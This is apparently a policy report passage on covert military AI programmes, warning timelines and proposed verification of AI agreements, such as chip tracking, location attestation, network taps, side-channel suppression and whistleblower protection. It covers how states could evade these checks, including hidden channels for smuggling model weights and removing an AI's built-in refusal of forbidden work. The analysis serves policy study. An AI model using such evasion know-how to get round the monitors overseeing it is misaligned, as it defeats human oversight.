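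The fate of the INF Treaty bears this out, since the United States knew of a Russian violation early enough but made its main response late. On-site inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed their missiles. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States became aware of a Russian violation some time after 2010. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the prohibited missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) noted that the Trump administration had not yet identified a way forward. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, more than two years after the deployment began.

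Delay does less damage when the weapon is large and slow to build. In 1983 the United States discovered a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) dates the resulting dispute from 1983 to 1993, but the Soviet Union never finished the radar, so it gained nothing from the delay. A targeting model could go through many versions in that time.

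Doing nothing can also be sensible. Woolf notes that the Bush administration saw no reason to build more weapons even if Russia broke the Moscow Treaty of 2002, because the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's. With covert AI research, leaders would more often hesitate because they were unsure whether the programme existed or what it could do. Any estimate of how long a response takes should include the months they spend arguing about this.

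### What a hidden weapon cannot do

Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the owner, because a weapon cannot deter or coerce a rival that doesn't know it exists. Green and Long take their example from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general attacks. A state that wants to use a weapon for deterrence or coercion has to reveal it, and the rival can then begin to respond.

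The F-117 was useless in this way for several years. Mahnken writes that the Air Force nearly used it against Libya in 1986, but that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. It first saw combat in 1989.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the rival would have trouble countering it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. The Soviets could have changed their codes and procedures, but this would have been expensive, and their air defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul. But the United States kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems. The Soviets could probably have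 defeated that programme fairly easily.

This pattern helps a state that suspects a rival of hiding a weapon. States have the most reason to reveal the weapons that take longest to counter, and those that stay hidden tend to be quick to counter once found. But a quick remedy doesn't help a state that first learns of the weapon when the war starts.

The owner also chooses when to reveal a weapon. The Pentagon revealed the F-117 five years after it became operational, and a state that wanted to blackmail a rival could likewise wait until its weapon was in service. Green and Long, like Holmes, suggest showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works, so the rival would know it was in danger but not how to respond.

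The need to reveal a weapon in order to deter or threaten rivals gives them some protection against threats in peacetime. It gives them very little against a surprise attack, because a state planning one has no need to deter anyone and can keep its weapon hidden until the attack. Secrecy can make war more likely even when the weapon's owner is peaceful. Mahnken warns that rivals who don't know about America's classified weapons may overestimate their own chances and be more willing to use force.

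### How early is early enough

Warning is timely if

discovery date + response time ≤ fielding date

Suppose a covert programme takes 42 months from the first idea to fielding. In month 12 it orders parts for a prototype, and a rival's analysts take three months to work out what the orders mean, so discovery comes in month 15. If the response takes 36 months, it is ready in month 51, nine months after fielding. A rival that already had a prototype of its countermeasure might need only 24 months and would then be ready in month 39, three months before fielding.

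Now suppose AI halves the length of every stage of the covert programme but doesn't speed up the rival. The programme orders its parts in month 6 and fields the weapon in month 21. The analysts still need three months, so they discover the programme in month 9. The 36-month response is ready in month 45, and the gap between the weapon and the response grows from nine months to 24.

Halving every stage may be realistic for software but not for hardware. If design and prototypes take the first 24 of the 42 months, and AI halves only those 24 months, fielding comes in month 30 and the gap is 15 months. The rival may also have AI. The table shows these cases and a few others.

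| Case | Discovery (month) | Response time (months) | Response ready (month) | Fielding (month) | Gap (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | 15 | 36 | 51 | 42 | 9 |
| No help from AI; rival has a prototype ready | 15 | 24 | 39 | 42 | None |
| AI halves the programme's design and prototype work | 9 | 36 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| AI halves the whole programme | 9 | 36 | 45 | 21 | 24 |
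| AI halves the whole programme; rival has a prototype ready | 9 | 24 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| AI halves the whole programme and the response | 9 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| AI halves the whole programme and the response; rival has a prototype ready | 9 | 12 | 21 | 21 | None |

These invented numbers illustrate when better intelligence can help. In the first case, the rival would have to discover the programme by month 6 to respond in time. With a prototype ready, it could discover the programme as late as month 18. At a 20% annual chance of discovery, having the prototype raises the probability of timely warning from 11% to 28%. If AI halves the length of the covert programme but doesn't speed up the response, the 36-month response takes longer than the entire programme. Even if the rival discovered the programme on its first day, it would be 15 months late. It would have to shorten its response, slow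 the programme, or begin preparing before it had any evidence.

The harm done by a delay of some months depends largely on how quickly the other state can deploy the new technology. Lockheed took about eight years to deliver 59 F-117s, or roughly seven a year, so a rival that was nine months late would have faced five or six. But an army can copy a targeting model to every suitable drone in days, so the rival would face nearly the full advantage from the start of the delay.

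The harm also depends on how smoothly AI's abilities grow. Pruet and colleagues reason that if abilities improve gradually as developers add resources, the side that is behind would not suffer an unacceptable loss by waiting. If abilities jump abruptly, a small lead could be decisive, and a nine-month gap might matter as much as a 24-month one. Pruet and colleagues leave open which to expect. They also describe a mixture of the two, in which AI is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, and give its rapid progress in cyber security as an example.

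## How verification could be strengthened

A state could discover a rival's covert programme sooner if the rival had agreed to verification. Mittelsteadt adopts a United Nations definition of verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a state is meeting its obligations. States have accepted few obligations that cover military AI research, so most of the verification tools proposed for AI would first need a new agreement.

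States can spy without an agreement and look for anything, while verification covers only what they have agreed to open up. But verification can put inspectors inside buildings that satellites can only observe from above. Espionage and verification also support each other. Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START (2010) allowed each side to use national technical means and forbade the other side to interfere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

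Governments, not inspectors, decide how to respond to a violation. The IAEA, for example, reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council. If inspectors found 3,000 chips missing from a data centre, the cause might be theft, bad bookkeeping or a covert programme, and governments would have to decide how much suspicion to tolerate. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer inspection, ask the state to temporarily switch off the chips, and finally impose partial penalties. An agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

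### Declaring sites and checking the list

Nuclear inspections are the main model for verifying AI agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep them under surveillance. They also search for undeclared sites, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. An agreement on AI chips could work in much the same way, though inspectors would also have to track new chips and check what owners were using their chips for.

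A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one, the state would build an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared sites. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, which came later, have had no known major failures, though that record cannot include undetected violations.

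Baker and colleagues propose a system in which any organisation with thousands of advanced AI chips would declare where the chips were and how it used them. Governments might worry that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared information at least as sensitive when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start checking such a list almost immediately. They would visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

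Another proposal, called location attestation, is for chips to report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and a very quick answer would prove that it was nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key so that no other device could reply in its place. This would spare states many visits by foreign inspectors, but it would probably need chips that are better protected against tampering, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

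Inspectors may not have time to visit every site. Suppose a state has declared 200 and they choose 40 at random. If one site is violating the agreement, they have a 20% chance of visiting it. If four are, the chance of missing all four is

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.41

The inspectors leave out 160 of the 200 sites, so the first violating site has a 160 in 200 chance of being left out. If it is left out, the second has a 159 in 199 chance, and so on. The inspectors therefore have about a 59% chance of visiting at least one violating site.

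To raise that chance to 90%, inspectors would have to visit 87 sites if four were in violation and 180 if only one was. These figures hold only if they recognise every violation they come across. If they recognised only half, 40 visits would have a 34% chance of exposing at least one of the four sites, and a 10% chance of exposing the site if there was only one.

Random inspections are thus much better at catching widespread cheating than a single secret project, and a state hiding a weapon would probably have just one. Drawing a new random sample of 40 sites each year would raise the chance of visiting that project's site to 67% within five years, but the weapon might be in service by then. Inspectors could improve their chances by choosing suspicious sites, though their choices might reveal what their intelligence services knew. However they chose from the list, they would miss any site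 that the state had left off it.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory where inspectors could not do this.

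This system is also only a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether it is technically possible. They do not examine legal, commercial or political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China makes some of its own AI chips, so American officials would want inspectors in Chinese factories, and China would presumably want the same access to American ones.

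If tracking worked perfectly, a covert programme could use only chips that had already escaped notice when the agreement began. These would soon be a small share of the world's total. For example, 1% of the chips in existence at the end of 2025 would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.1% of the 200 million that *AI 2040* assumes for 2029. That many chips would still be more than enough for a weapons laboratory that didn't need to keep up with the largest AI companies.

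### Checking what declared chips do

A data centre on the list can still do forbidden work. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of detecting this, which they call layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, all rely partly on people who know about the work.

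The security features could make a chip record its own work. The chip would run only approved basic software, which would produce a signed certificate of the code and data the chip had used to train a model or generate an answer. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties put secret data into a program that both have approved and get back only the result. A foreign inspector could use this feature to test a model without being able to copy it.

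Some of this technology already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the chip designers that have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot was useful, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to sabotage it, whereas a state with a covert programme would have one.

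Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by such a state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' security features, and manufacturers often put speed before security. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would also have to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

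External devices avoid some of these problems because both states could help design them and dismantle random samples. A network tap copies some of the data that chips send each other so a secure computer can compare it with the owner's declarations. To tap every connection, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and the most precise system might need a device for every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the link between the data centre and the outside world. That should require far fewer devices, though inspectors could not directly see what the chips sent each other.

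A tap is useful only if the data cannot go around it. A data centre's owner might try to build a hidden channel to smuggle a secret model in or out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes shielding, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections to make any such channel extremely slow, which would be much cheaper than blocking every possible signal.

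Suppose a hidden channel could carry 5,000 bits a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 560 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 8 bits, so moving it would take about three and a half years. A model with one billion parameters would take less than three weeks, and a 100-kilobyte research report would take under three minutes. The defence would therefore work well for containing large models but would do almost nothing to stop ideas from getting out.

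MIRI estimates, based on a three-week study, that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the protected chips and other equipment. The defence is a design that no determined opponent has yet tested.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a related limit on declared connections. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group but only a very slow connection to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would do little to stop a weapons laboratory that could do its work on 128 chips.

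Power sensors would help inspectors account for all the computing at a site. The owner would declare every large job, and inspectors would estimate how much processing each job needed. If the chips used much more power than the declared jobs required, they might also be running undeclared jobs. But at a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error in the estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

Inspectors also need to check that the owner really did the declared jobs, which they could do by running parts of them again. While training a model, the owner would save copies of it at regular intervals, along with the code and data. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they got approximately the same result. Researchers have published methods for doing this and for detecting made-up records, but dishonest owners might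 still be able to get around them. States would also need secure data centres that both sides trusted, because repeating the work on the owner's own computers would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

The technical tools therefore range from commercial products that are probably too easy to defeat to designs that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they had examined needed years of development. In June 2026 Scher still judged that most ways of checking how chips are used need substantial research first. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. This makes progress depend more on what states will let inspectors see.

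### Looking for what a state has not declared

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for undeclared sites is the part of the verification system most likely to fail as dangerous work requires less compute. They compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring chips whose location is already known.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. By comparison, Epoch AI begins to miss many data centres at about 100 MW. The estimate relies on one project that trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised all of those above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Classifying a picture is also easier than searching a country, so 10 MW is probably optimistic for a real search. If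 a state concealed its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that one with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

The draft treaty from Scher and his colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Even on the optimistic estimate, the smallest site analysts could usually find would be more than 600 times that size.

A challenge inspection lets a state follow up a suspicion about a particular site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher suggests an AI agreement could include the same right, perhaps with approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Inspectors could search files and computers as well as buildings.

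No state has ever used this right under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but governments may also be reluctant to make an accusation that could turn out to be wrong. Baker explains that nuclear inspectors investigate suspicious sites much more often under agreements that make such visits politically easy. An AI agreement could do the same by treating short-notice visits as routine, so that requesting one would not imply an accusation.

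Inspectors still need someone to tell them where to look. Whistleblowers might do this, and governments wouldn't need new technology to protect them. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, since an engineer can't recognise a false declaration without reading it. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone did, attending a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors would ask only about compliance, so that employees could report a violation without revealing other secrets.

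A programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. They can remain anonymous, are protected against retaliation and receive 10–30% of the money the government collects. Scher reports that the programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An arms control agreement might not produce any fines to share, so its members would probably have to set up a fund. Money would also do little to protect whistleblowers whose government could imprison them or threaten their relatives, so Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to the whole family.

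A large AI project has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A covert programme would probably have far fewer, especially if AI systems did most of the work. Baker and colleagues mention that states could require such systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A programme could remove this behaviour, but the person who did so would be another potential whistleblower.

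Interviews may reveal a violation even when nobody wants to report it. Inspectors can ask many employees the same narrow questions separately and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though an official in the room might frighten the researcher into silence.

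Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency give polygraph tests to all their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would support research into better lie detectors. Baker and colleagues do not recommend this research, because a reliable lie detector would also be valuable to a repressive government.

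Several layers of verification help less if the same precaution defeats them all. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a programme, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 66%. But a small, loyal and closely watched team would make all three less likely to work. Technical checks are valuable partly because they can fail for different reasons than these methods do.

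### Three inspections or seven

No verification system detects everything, so states have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but they might also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

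Neither number, three inspections or seven, came from a scientific calculation. Suppose there were 50 doubtful tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven, and neither would give much assurance. In practice they would choose the most suspicious tremors, so the value of each visit would depend on how well seismologists had narrowed down the list. It would also depend on whether a small risk of exposure was enough to deter cheating. Scientists could inform these judgements but could not determine how much risk was acceptable.

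Opponents and supporters of a ban could both use the science selectively. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed conditions in which this would work well and argued that any chance of evasion was too great. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording as well as the number of inspections, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have needed intrusive inspections.

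Daley expects similar arguments about AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably and how fast. There is already little agreement on where to set a limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, but their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous work, but it would be harder to verify because smaller training runs are easier to hide, and it would give critics more possible violations to worry about.

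Better monitoring might not settle the argument. Daley thinks states will limit access if they fear that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets. Critics can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. He suggests that experts from both sides test the monitoring tools together, before governments take fixed positions, to measure what each tool can detect, what secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

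The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides a precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of its verification system, so negotiators could rely on methods that experts from several countries already understood. AI changes too fast for a 20-year programme, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that the experts can revise. Shared results would at least make it harder for opponents to exaggerate weaknesses in the methods, though governments would still have to decide how much inspection to accept.

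### Military sites and research

Most technical tools are for finding large civilian training runs, which are easier to verify than military research. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They say an agreement might restrict military models by limiting the use of weapons data in training, but warn that small systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, far too few for power sensors to detect.

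Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect military equipment without seeing all of its software. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for functions such as navigation, communications and firing. If an agreement required a person to decide whether to fire, the state would show inspectors only the firing subsystem and the source of its commands, which would form a "verification zone". The rest of the drone could stay secret, but inspectors would have to assume that AI might control anything in it. If the firing subsystem accepted commands from one of the secret parts, the drone would fail the inspection.

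Inspectors could then record a cryptographic hash of the approved software and compare it with a new one at the next visit. A hash is a short code computed from the program, and it would differ if anyone had altered the software. This method is also only a proposal. Inspectors could learn whether AI was able to fire the weapon, but not how well AI identified targets or what the laboratory was developing next.

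Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on research. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves. Inspectors could work there full time, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power station in the country since 1978. AI systems could read research code and report only possible violations. Staff might have to register their plans before starting an experiment. All of this would be possible at a military laboratory if the state allowed it, but few states would let a rival's inspectors work at a site where they might learn its secrets.

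A declared computing centre that secretly designed warheads would be a slightly easier case, because inspectors could ask whether its declared work made sense. For example, Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on weather simulations. This check would be less helpful at a national weather centre, which has good reason to run such simulations. Inspectors there would need to repeat some of the calculations or examine the records.

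Undeclared laboratories are the hardest case for verification. Scher thinks secret data centres are the greatest difficulty for any restriction on AI research, and that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects. Inspectors could also examine large training runs at declared sites for unfamiliar methods. This would make it harder for a secret laboratory to use a method it had invented in training runs too large for its own chips. But the check would not affect a laboratory developing a missile design or a hacking tool, which needs no large training run.

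The table compares the main tools for a small military laboratory that its state has not declared.

| Tool | Readiness | Use against the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods; ready to adapt | None, because the laboratory is not on the list |
| Location attestation | Proposed | Could reveal newer chips, but not older ones without the feature |
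| Records that chips keep of their own use | Security features on sale; one pilot has tested confidential evaluations | Possible if all its chips have secure features and inspectors can obtain the records |
| Network taps | Proposed | None until inspectors find the site |
| Power sensors and partial re-running | Proposed, with some published methods | None until inspectors find the site; small jobs may escape notice even then |
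| Interviews | In use in other fields | Good if inspectors know whom to ask |
| Protected whistleblowers | In use in financial regulation; proposed for AI | Good if somebody knows enough and is willing to talk |
| Challenge inspections | Available for chemical weapons but never used; proposed for AI | Good if somebody has identified the site |
| Verification zones | Proposed | None, because they apply to equipment that a state presents for inspection |

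The verification tools that still work are mostly old ones that depend on people. A whistleblower could tell inspectors about a covert laboratory, a challenge inspection could get them inside, and interviews could help them understand what they found. But each step could fail. A state could delay the inspection or remove evidence while diplomats argued about access, and even an honest whistleblower might know only part of the project.

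An agreement could begin before all of these problems are solved. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later gained access to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, which mattered more to both. States could begin by declaring large civilian data centres and testing the monitoring equipment there. If they later became willing to open military sites, they would already have experienced inspectors and working equipment.

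## Arms control agreements and when rivals accept them

Inspectors can enter a rival's laboratory only if the rival agrees, and states seldom agree to inspections of weapons they value. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call arms control "the exception, rather than the rule" when countries compete over weapons. They use the term for agreements that control weapons at any stage, from research to use in war. An agreement on military AI could therefore take many forms, and rivals would accept some much more readily than others.

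### Treaties, voluntary steps and unspoken restraint

A binding limit is a legal promise, such as the New START treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each for the United States and Russia. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's intentions clearer without limiting its forces, such as a hotline between leaders or advance notice of a military exercise. Under tacit restraint, each side holds back without a signed agreement because it expects the other to do the same.

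Lamberth and Scharre describe a case of tacit restraint from early in the Second World War. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would do the same to German ones. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

According to Lamberth and Scharre, an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. Armies used poison gas in the First World War although treaties forbade it, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among countries that export missile technology, has had some success. Reciprocity matters more. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 by the political scientist James Morrow, who found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did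 too.

Reciprocity works only if each side can see what the other is doing. When bombs fell on London, everyone there knew it, but a state that quietly gave up research on AI targeting could not easily show its rival that it had stopped, and could not tell whether the rival had followed. Tacit restraint is therefore least likely to work for the research hardest to detect. Confidence-building measures set no limits, so there is nothing to verify, but a covert programme could carry on alongside them.

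### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators could limit military AI at any stage from research to use in combat. The table gives a hypothetical rule for each stage, how easily rivals would notice a breach, and a precedent.

| What the agreement limits | Possible rule for military AI | How visible a breach would be | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | No AI-aided design of new nerve agents | Barely visible, since a few people and chips may be enough | The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
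| Compute | No more than a set number of chips outside inspected sites | Fairly visible for giant data centres, barely for small clusters | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped its enriched uranium and working centrifuges |
| Tests | No test flights of large drone swarms | Visible outdoors, invisible in simulation | The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
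| Numbers fielded | A ceiling on armed drones above a certain size | Visible for large equipment, but not for the software inside | New START |
| Uses | No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Perhaps visible after an attack, though rivals may never learn who or what decided | The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war |

Limits on research would stop a weapon earliest, but they are the hardest to check. Limits on use constrain a state much later, because it can comply with them fully until it attacks. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol, they declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. That threat is credible for poison gas because victims can tell that gas was used. It would be less credible for AI targeting, because victims of an air strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the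 target.

A limit on the number of missiles applies whether or not AI helped to design them, so inspectors could count missiles as they leave the factory and would not need to find hidden data centres. Such limits would reduce the danger from AI-aided design of large weapons without new methods of verifying AI. They would not stop a state from using AI to make each permitted missile more accurate, and they would not work for cyber weapons, which nobody can count.

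### Inspections that reveal too much

Two states may be unable to reach an arms control agreement even when both would prefer one to an arms race. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Lamberth and Scharre quote. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but inspections may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in an arms race or a war.

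An invented example, much simpler than a full model, shows how this can make agreement impossible. Suppose two states would each save 10 units by not racing. A state that cheated without being caught would gain 30, and one that inspectors caught would lose 20. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

20 × *p* ≥ 30 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* has to be at least 0.6. Now suppose the harm from revealed weaknesses grows in proportion to *p* and would reach 25 if inspectors were certain to catch everything. A state will accept the agreement only if 25 × *p* is no more than the 10 it saves, so *p* can be at most 0.4. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, and the two states keep building weapons that both would rather do without.

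Better tools could make this agreement possible. Confidential computing and verification zones, for example, are meant to limit what inspectors learn about unrelated secrets. If such tools reduced the maximum harm to 15, states could accept a *p* of up to 0.67. Better spying would also help. If satellites and informants already had a 40% chance of exposing a cheat, inspectors would need to catch only a third of the cheats that those sources missed, and states would accept that even at the original level of harm. However, satellites have almost no chance of finding anything at small AI laboratories, so detection there would depend almost entirely on inspectors.

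The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets is probably worse for software than for missiles. Counting missiles in their silos doesn't teach an inspector enough to stop one in flight, but reading a targeting model's code and training data may teach him how to fool it, and an army could use that knowledge within weeks. Governments would have to worry about this even if the inspector was honest, because his own government might question him when he got home.

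### Which technologies rivals have managed to limit

Nearly every technology that states have limited by treaty also has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why arms control fails. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology matter more. They chose 24 military technologies to cover all the main kinds of modern weapon, and used case studies to judge how each scored on both features and what problems negotiators had faced.

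Their first variable is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. They judge this by a technology's physical form, production and deployment. In the 1970s, for example, the same rocket technology looked quite different at a civilian launch centre, where rockets stood above ground, than in a military silo at an isolated range. When outsiders can't tell the difference, inspectors have to look more closely.

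The second variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Ships have many uses, unlike long-range rockets, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also see other naval vessels and commercial secrets. High integration therefore makes each inspection riskier for the host.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states restrict inspectors' access but need less of it |
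| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: agreements almost never emerge |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. A net that clears debris from orbit looks much like a net for catching a rival's satellite, and inspecting them closely enough to tell them apart would have exposed other secrets.

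The study is limited because it deliberately leaves out politics to isolate the effect of technology, and because the two researchers judged the variables themselves, presumably knowing which negotiations had succeeded. Even so, the pattern explains why states did not agree more often to limit weapons that were merely expensive or made everyone less safe. The simpler theory that states refuse only to limit weapons that promise them an advantage does not explain this.

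AI research belongs in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. A team that improves image recognition may be trying to detect tumours or tanks, and armies, banks and hospitals all use the results of AI research. Drones are also in the dead zone, according to Vaynman and Volpe, because many military models look the same as civilian ones. Large, missile-carrying drones are easier to recognise than small quadcopters, so a limit on large drones might be more practical than a limit on all drones.

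Outsiders can usually find the biggest data centres but cannot see what they are used for, and much of the economy depends on them. An agreement that banned only military computing would therefore fall in the dead zone. If an agreement limited all large-scale AI computing, inspectors would not have to tell military uses from civilian ones. But much of the burden would then fall on civilian companies, and inspectors could still learn their secrets.

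By contrast, a long-range missile developed by a secret AI programme would belong at the top left of the table, among the weapons that states have found easiest to limit. Negotiators would do better to try to limit the missile than the research behind it.

### Conditions for success

Lamberth and Scharre draw similar conclusions from a broader history of arms control. They think an agreement's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can carry it out.

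Whether states want an arms control agreement depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness". States gave up bullets that leave glass shards in the body fairly easily, because they cause suffering without helping to win wars. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than chemical ones, but states have found them so useful that nuclear disarmament is still out of reach. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. A weapon can also seem horrible because it is destabilising, for example if it gives states a reason to strike first.

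Whether states can carry out an agreement depends on four things:

- **Clarity.** Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- **Control over compliance.** States find a rule harder to keep if their forces might break it by accident, as the German bombers did over London.
- **Verification.** States need some way to check on one another, though this can be their own intelligence rather than formal inspections.
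- **The number of countries.** The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances.

Complicated rules can work when other conditions are favourable. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had very detailed rules, but only two countries had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built in peacetime, not what they did in battle.

Covert military AI research meets few of these conditions. Its military value may be great, and the state doing the research may not know how great until the work is finished. A ban on all military AI would be clear, but states would not accept it because armies use AI for everything from maintenance to targeting. A narrower ban would need a precise definition of the forbidden software. An AI system might also break a rule in a way that no commander intended. Rules about the largest models would need fewer countries to agree, because the United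 States and China lead their development, but dozens of countries could develop a drone that picks its own targets.

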